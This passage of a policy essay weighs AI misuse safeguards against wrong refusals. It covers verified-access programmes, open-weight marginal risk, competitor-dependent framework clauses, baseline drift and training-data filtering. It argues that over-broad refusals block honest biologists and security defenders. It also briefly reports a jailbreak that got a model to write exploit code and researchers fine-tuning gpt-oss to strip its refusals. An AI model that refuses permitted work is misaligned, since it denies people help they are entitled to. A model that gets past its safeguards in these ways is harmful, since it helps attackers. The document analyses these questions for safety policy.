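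Some defenders will never qualify for access. Anthropic may turn down organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, or that work in countries where the government could force them to hand over access. A hospital in such a country needs protection as much as one elsewhere.

The programme also gives criminals a new target, because a stolen account with relaxed safeguards is worth more to them than an ordinary one. This may be why Anthropic requires members to replace API keys at least every seven days and will stop accepting API keys for Defense Access in mid-December.

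Access for biologists has developed more slowly. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers professionals its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards, but it was open only by invitation in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to drug companies. In an announcement for academic scientists, Anthropic said those working in biology and chemistry would be limited to Opus-class models for now. Identity checks are also less reassuring in biology. The virologists on the relay platform had genuine scientific jobs, but it was hard to know what their research was for.

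### Narrower safeguards

Companies can help unverified users by blocking fewer kinds of work. According to NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, Claude Opus 5 lets every user search source code for flaws but blocks the same search in compiled programs, which machines can run but people can't easily read. Developers normally have their programs' source code, while outsiders often have only the compiled version. This distinction protects open-source software less well because anyone can read its source code.

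Another approach is to limit what users receive. The Mythos 5 code scans, for example, return findings without giving users access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announces plans to extend this to other companies' security products, whose users can't ask for an exploit because they can't give the model instructions. This works well for routine tasks such as scanning code, but less well for unusual investigations, where investigators may need to ask questions that the product's designers didn't anticipate.

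### Defenders who can switch and defenders who can't

If attackers can switch to an open-weight model when a closed one refuses, so can many defenders. As open models improve, a refusal becomes less of an obstacle to attackers and honest users alike. Hugging Face, for example, could do without Claude because GLM-5.2 was good enough to read an attack log.

However, honest users may switch to open models less readily than determined attackers. Their employers may forbid Chinese models, or they may have no suitable hardware and no time to find any. A bank's security team, for example, probably can't send confidential records to an unvetted company that rents out a model with its safeguards removed, though an attacker can use one freely. As open models catch up, the harm that wrong refusals do to honest users may therefore shrink more slowly than the protection safeguards provide, which supports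 the critics.

Defenders who need abilities that no open model has yet can't avoid refusals by switching to an open model. Mozilla's search for Firefox flaws relied on Mythos Preview, which no open-weight model was known to match. A biologist who needs Fable 5's full ability to design a drug is in the same position. Refusals to use these abilities prevent the most harm but also hinder honest users the most, so this is where verified access is most valuable. For work that open models already do well, companies may do better to relax the safeguard for everyone.

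### When to loosen a safeguard

A company should loosen a safeguard on a particular kind of request when the harm it still prevents is worth less than the losses from its wrong refusals. Using the earlier formula for successes prevented, the condition is:

N × b × (p_c − s × p_o) × H < R × c

The left side is the number of successful attacks the safeguard prevents, multiplied by H, the average damage from each. On the right, R is the number of wrong refusals and c is the average loss from each. If blocked requests lead to investigations that stop attacks, the value of those investigations belongs on the left too, unless the company could detect the same attackers while answering their requests.

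As an invented example, suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, the safeguard blocks 80% of them, and 90% of the blocked attempts continue on an open-weight model. Attempts succeed 10% of the time on the closed model, and each success causes $50,000 of damage. On the open model, the success rate starts at 2% and later rises to 10%. The safeguard also wrongly refuses 20,000 requests a year, at an average loss of $50 each. That loss falls to $30 when the open model improves and some honest users switch to it.

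| Situation | Damage prevented per year | Loss from wrong refusals per year | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model is much weaker | $3.28 million | $1 million | Keep the safeguard |
| Open model is equally useful | $400,000 | $600,000 | Loosen it |
| Open model is equally useful, but verified access removes 15,000 wrong refusals | $400,000 | $150,000 | Keep it for unverified users |

In the second row, the safeguard still prevents eight successful attacks a year, but it is no longer worth having in that form. In the third row, exempting verified users is better for the company than dropping the safeguard, provided that verification costs less than $250,000 and few attackers pass it.

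The figures are very different for a catastrophe. If an engineered epidemic would cost $1 trillion, a safeguard that lowers its yearly probability by one in a million is worth $1 million a year. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so for biological weapons the decision depends heavily on judgement. A wrong refusal may also cost much more than $30, since it could delay a medicine.

Anthropic already applies part of this condition. It says that if many widely available models can find a software flaw, it is better to let Fable 5 find it too, so that defenders can fix it. Its proposed scale for rating jailbreaks works similarly. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw made public in December 2021, would have been serious then, but would get the lowest rating today because every scanner can detect the flaw.

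But the company did not follow this principle in June 2026. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Blocking the technique therefore denied attackers almost nothing. Anthropic nevertheless trained a classifier that blocks it more than 99% of the time but also causes more wrong refusals in routine coding. Anthropic was under unusual pressure because the US government had responded to Amazon's report with export controls that led the company to withdraw the model from everyone.

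The new classifier can reasonably be defended as a safety margin, since blocking a harmless task may also stop dangerous requests that resemble it. To apply the condition properly, a company has to count every attack that would get through if it narrowed the margin, not only those that use the disputed task. Anthropic would need to show that the wider margin stops such attacks. Its finding that other models could do the disputed task doesn't settle whether it does.

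## Developers who justify their choices by what others have released

When Anthropic tested the technique that Amazon's researchers had used on Fable 5, it checked whether other companies' models could do the same work. Developers also make such comparisons for decisions beyond refusals. A company with a closed model can cite a competitor's release as a reason to relax its safeguards, and a company with an open-weight model can cite one as a reason to publish. Either may be right about its own case. But every release gives the next developer another model to compare its own with, so a series of decisions that each look harmless can end with a dangerous model available to everyone.

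### Marginal risk

These comparisons estimate marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to that from existing models and other tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, based a method for assessing open-weight models on marginal risk. They thought many studies had shown a model doing something dangerous without checking whether people could already do it another way. A model that gives accurate facts about a virus adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia.

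Their assessment has six steps. They worked through it for two kinds of misuse, as things stood in early 2024.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | Individuals target people they know or public figures |
| Establish the existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools | People already use photo editing and face-swapping, and one bot made over 100,000 images |
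| Establish the existing defences | Layered security, and rewards for reporting flaws | Online platforms take down known images |
| Look for evidence of added risk | No evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models | Anyone can use a model that someone else has adapted to depict a particular person |
| Ask how easily people could defend against it | Defenders can use the same models | Hard, because the models run on ordinary phones and laptops |
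| State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models already released |

They concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and considerable risk in the second. They also applied the six steps to seven published studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six hadn't shown an increase in risk, though that didn't mean they were wrong.

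The verdict on software flaws no longer looks sound. It relied on the assumption that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved, but by 2026 an open-weight model could turn Firefox patches into working exploits. An assessment of marginal risk holds only for the time when it is made, but weights released partly because of it stay public.

The result also depends on the baseline the assessor compares the model with. An open-weight model may add a lot to what people can do with a search engine and almost nothing to what they can do with a closed model. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the closed model is safe, because its safeguards may be easy to defeat. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, adds that such comparisons can mislead because developers rarely use the same baseline.

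Kapoor and colleagues' method for assessing marginal risk leaves out the benefits of publishing a model and the downsides of withholding it, and it can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of. They did not present it as a complete basis for deciding what to release, so a developer who publishes a model simply because its marginal risk looks small is relying on it for more than they claimed it could do.

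### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Large AI companies publish frameworks that describe which abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model has them. Some of these promises depend on what competitors do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates an ability as High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI promises not to release a model with a High ability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. But when it announced the framework, OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

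OpenAI said that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also check that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the exception drew immediate criticism.

A company that accepts the futility argument can claim to meet the condition about overall risk, because on that argument weaker safeguards add no risk. OpenAI would make that judgement itself, with very little evidence about how many attackers switch models. The requirement to stay more protective than the competitor is also weak if the competitor has almost no safeguards, because OpenAI could drop most of its own and still comply.

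Open-weight models make the exception easier to invoke. Anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, so an open-weight release by a leading developer arguably never has safeguards comparable to those on a closed service. On that reading, one open-weight release of a High model would be enough to invoke the exception.

OpenAI is firmer about which models count as dangerous. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help with making known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Later releases by other companies don't change that comparison. A competitor's model could therefore give OpenAI a reason to relax the safeguards on a dangerous model, but not to reclassify the model as harmless. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, uses the same 2021 baseline. When OpenAI published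 it in May 2026, the company said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023. Its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in the document, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI was also strengthening its monitoring during development. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) put the extra computing this required at about 20%. A competitor that does no such monitoring doesn't need the extra computing, which is one reason companies want exceptions.

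Other companies have written similar conditions. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic said that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. It promised in that case to acknowledge the total risk and press the US government to regulate. Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, went further by dropping the pledge to pause development whenever the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic no longer commits to pausing if it has no significant lead over its competitors.

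The February 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework warned that the company's adoption of its own measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's 2025 framework defined danger partly by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that only matched existing tools would not qualify. OpenAI credits Meta's framework with influencing its own list of criteria, one of which is that a harm must be "net new".

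The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, is stricter about which models a developer may use for comparison. A developer can skip some work, including an independent outside evaluation, if its model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. But the developer must know the reference model in detail and have no good reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable, so it can't use this provision to excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a competitor's equally dangerous one.

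The framework Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI applies the same idea to open-weight releases. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones, standard testing for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below. How much testing an open model gets therefore depends partly on how fast closed models improve.

### The case for publishing gpt-oss

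The counterpart to the futility argument is that publishing an open-weight model does little harm because comparable models already exist. OpenAI made a careful version of this argument when it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025.

Developers had usually reported only how often a new open-weight model refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. They imagined attackers who couldn't build such a model from scratch but had technical expertise and over a million dollars to spend on retraining one.

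The team rewarded gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, for answering unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. This did little damage to its general abilities. To improve its biology skills, the team trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory instructions with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. They also trained it on 264 contest puzzles to improve its hacking.

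They then compared it with three other open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. For biology, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent what an attacker might get through jailbreaks.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one, worse on three | Usually the best, often by a small margin |
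| Four biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what people could already do in biology but did not significantly advance it. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The team didn't retrain the other open models, so they underestimated what attackers could get from those models and made gpt-oss look riskier by comparison. But they also acknowledged that their training data and tools were limited, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

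OpenAI argued that gpt-oss was below the level it considered dangerous and not much better than existing open models. Publishing the model was reasonable if the first claim is true, whatever other developers had done. If the first claim is false, the second shows only that other dangerous models were already available.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel objected that OpenAI had relied on "a moving target" and its own internal framework, without outside oversight. SecureBio ran some of the tests, but OpenAI decided what the results meant. Özcan and colleagues also pointed out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable open models within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations.

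The choice of o3 as a baseline shows how much the case for open release depends on closed models' safeguards. A version of o3 without refusals is a fair comparison only if attackers can get past o3's actual safeguards. If they can't, then without gpt-oss they would have had to use a weaker open model, so gpt-oss gives them more than the comparison suggests. Better safeguards on closed models therefore increase the marginal risk of releasing an equally capable open-weight model, and give its developer a stronger reason to withhold it.

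The 2025 essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates that publishing models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would cause around 100,000 deaths a year on average, mostly through a small chance of a severe pandemic. The estimate is very uncertain, and it is relative to a world in which nobody publishes such models and closed models have high-quality safeguards. If closed developers dropped those safeguards, the same release would add far fewer deaths, but only because closed models would already be causing those deaths.

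The essay still concludes that the benefits of releasing such models would probably outweigh the deaths, because open weights help researchers work on preventing a greater disaster, the loss of human control over AI. It does not campaign for their release, however. Even a marginal risk this large doesn't settle whether to publish.

Closed and open developers can also use each other's decisions to justify their own. A closed developer relaxes its safeguards because an open-weight model can already do the same things. Another developer then releases a somewhat better open model because the closed service's customers can already get that help. Each is right about what the other did, but neither would have had this excuse if the other had held back.

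### How the baseline drifts

Suppose developers agree to publish an open-weight model only if it scores at most five points higher than the best existing open model. Suppose also that a model needs a score of 50 to give material help with some attack.

| Release | Score | Gain over the previous release | Gain over the first release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | – | – |
| B | 44 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 48 | 4 | 8 |
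| D | 52 | 4 | 12 |

Every release complies with the rule, but D crosses the threshold. The rule would have stopped a developer from going straight from A to D, but it permits the same increase in three steps, and scores could rise to 60 or 90 in the same way. Frequent releases also make each step smaller and so easier to defend.

Measurement error makes the drift harder to notice. Wallace and colleagues report that some of their results were uncertain by several percentage points. If the scores in the table were uncertain by five points either way, a developer could truthfully say with each release that the new model was not measurably better than the last.

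Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that a series of releases could gradually push open models to dangerous levels, and they advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Tse and colleagues give similar advice and want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

Z.ai's recommendations could also become less strict as closed models improve. An open model that scores 52 when the best closed model scores 55 would get the standard tests for a frontier model. If the best closed model reaches 90 the following year, a new open model that scores 52 would count as far behind and get lighter tests, though it is just as dangerous. Tse and colleagues guard against this with "red lines", which stop a release regardless of how the model compares with others.

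A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, avoids both kinds of drift but becomes less informative every year. By 2026, even a modest new model may give novices more help than they could get in 2021, but no more than the models people already have on their laptops. Refusing to publish such a model would deny researchers and defenders a useful tool without making anyone safer, which is the best reason to assess marginal risk.

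Defenders of the method can also say that the table misapplies it by treating small gains in a score as small gains in risk. Kapoor and colleagues defined marginal risk as an increase in harm to society, not in a test score. If attacks become possible at a score of 50, D adds a great deal of risk despite gaining only four points, and a proper assessment would show this.

That defence works when danger begins abruptly and testers know where. If danger instead grows a little with every point, each release does add only a little, but developers are wrong to ignore it. Assessing marginal risk prevents drift only if developers add up the small increases and decide in advance how large the total may become.

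### "If I refuse, someone else will supply it"

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuses that one's contribution is tiny and that someone else would make it anyway.

To test the excuse about tiny contributions, Glover imagined a village where 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. In one version, 100 armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch. In the other, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover thought it absurd that the bandits could make their theft innocent by dividing it up. He argued that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for their share of it, even if nobody would notice that share. The developers of models B, C and D are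 in a similar position if the danger grows gradually.

The excuse that someone else would do it is harder to answer. Suppose a customer who plainly means to murder a relative asks a pharmacist for poison, and the pharmacist knows that the shop next door sells the same poison without asking questions. The relative will die whether or not the pharmacist sells it, because a customer who is refused will buy it next door.

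Refusing to sell the poison doesn't save the relative, but it means the pharmacist doesn't help to kill them. Most people would blame the pharmacist for selling it, and a court would be unlikely to accept the defence that the neighbour also stocked it. Glover discussed a similar principle, taken from the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, that a lie may come into the world, but not through me. People who judge actions only by their results have trouble accepting this principle, because it can look like caring more about one's own innocence than about the victim.

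A company can therefore have a reason to refuse clearly murderous requests even if all four premises of the futility argument are true. But this reason doesn't show that the refusal protects anyone, so a company that relies on it shouldn't claim to be preventing attacks. It also justifies fewer refusals than companies often make. The pharmacist has good grounds to refuse the customer who talks of murder, but not everyone who wants rat poison. Likewise, a company's responsibility for its own contribution is a stronger reason to refuse openly malicious requests than to use classifiers that block thousands of honest biologists to catch someone who could get the same help elsewhere.

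The pharmacist should also be less sure that the neighbour would make the sale. If the neighbour would refuse one such customer in ten, or one in ten would lose their nerve on the way there, the pharmacist's refusal saves a life one time in ten. The claim that refusing makes no difference is a prediction, and people who profit from a sale have a motive to believe it.

If both pharmacists use the same excuse, each is right that the other would sell, but they could prevent the relative's death by agreeing not to sell. AI companies that cite each other's *future* releases are in the same position. Each could truthfully say that holding back alone would achieve nothing, even though they would achieve a lot if they all held back.

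Models that are *already* public are different, because people have downloaded copies, and any danger these pose will remain even if whoever released them reconsiders. A developer can reasonably take such models as given when deciding what to do now. It has less excuse for treating the next open-weight model as inevitable, particularly if it would publish that model itself.

### What one company's choice does to others

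Companies copy each other's safety practices, so a closed developer's safeguards may affect models it doesn't control. In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues found that improvements in closed systems often inform work on open ones, and that closed developers frequently adopt methods from open models. The number of companies with published safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, and vetted security partners tested the model before anyone could download it. This resembles how closed developers release their most capable models, though nobody can show that Z.ai would have acted differently if those developers had been less careful.

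Such habits are still weak. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that one company can freely publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. They cite Meta, which published the weights of its most advanced models that year without any public assessment against its own framework. The essay on open-weight releases questions whether campaigning against relatively harmless releases, just to set a precedent, is worth the political fight. That doubt applies less to a company's safeguards on its own closed model, which set an example without anyone having to win an argument. The essay does call for holding companies to their published commitments and expecting a public case from any company that substantially weakens them.

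Legal duties could remove the excuse that competitors have released models without a safeguard, because a company can't gain an advantage over others by leaving out a safeguard that the law requires of everyone. So far, according to Zhang, governments have mostly required AI developers to disclose how they manage severe risks, not to adopt particular technical measures. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both largely take this approach. Disclosure still makes it harder to relax a safeguard quietly. Industry practice can also shape the law, since courts often judge whether a business was negligent partly by what others in the same industry do. If every closed developer abandoned its safeguards, it would be harder to argue that a developer without them had been negligent.

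Some safeguards built for closed models can also be used on open ones. Account bans can't, but a filter that recognises dangerous biology in conversations can also remove it from training data. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, reusing filters from its closed model GPT-4o, and also roughly halved the amount of data from several biology collections. The effect was disappointing. After Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount of biology data, it did about as well as gpt-oss on biology tests.

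Other results are more encouraging. Bengio and colleagues report evidence that filtering resists later tampering better than "unlearning", an attempt to remove knowledge after training that an attacker can reverse with fewer than 100 examples. Filtering seems to work better against complex tasks such as developing weapons than against simple ones such as writing offensive text. Tse and colleagues consider it one of the most durable defences available for open weights, but note that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. One guess, from the essay on open-weight releases, is that filtering out virology, perhaps with some unlearning, could cut the risk of bioterrorism by a factor of two or three. If that is even roughly right, work on recognising dangerous material for a closed model could also prevent harm through open models, which the closed model's classifiers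 don't screen.

Tse and colleagues suggest that developers who can't observe how people use their downloaded models should study abuse of comparable closed models to learn what to look for. Developers can do this only if closed providers keep monitoring their users and publish their findings.
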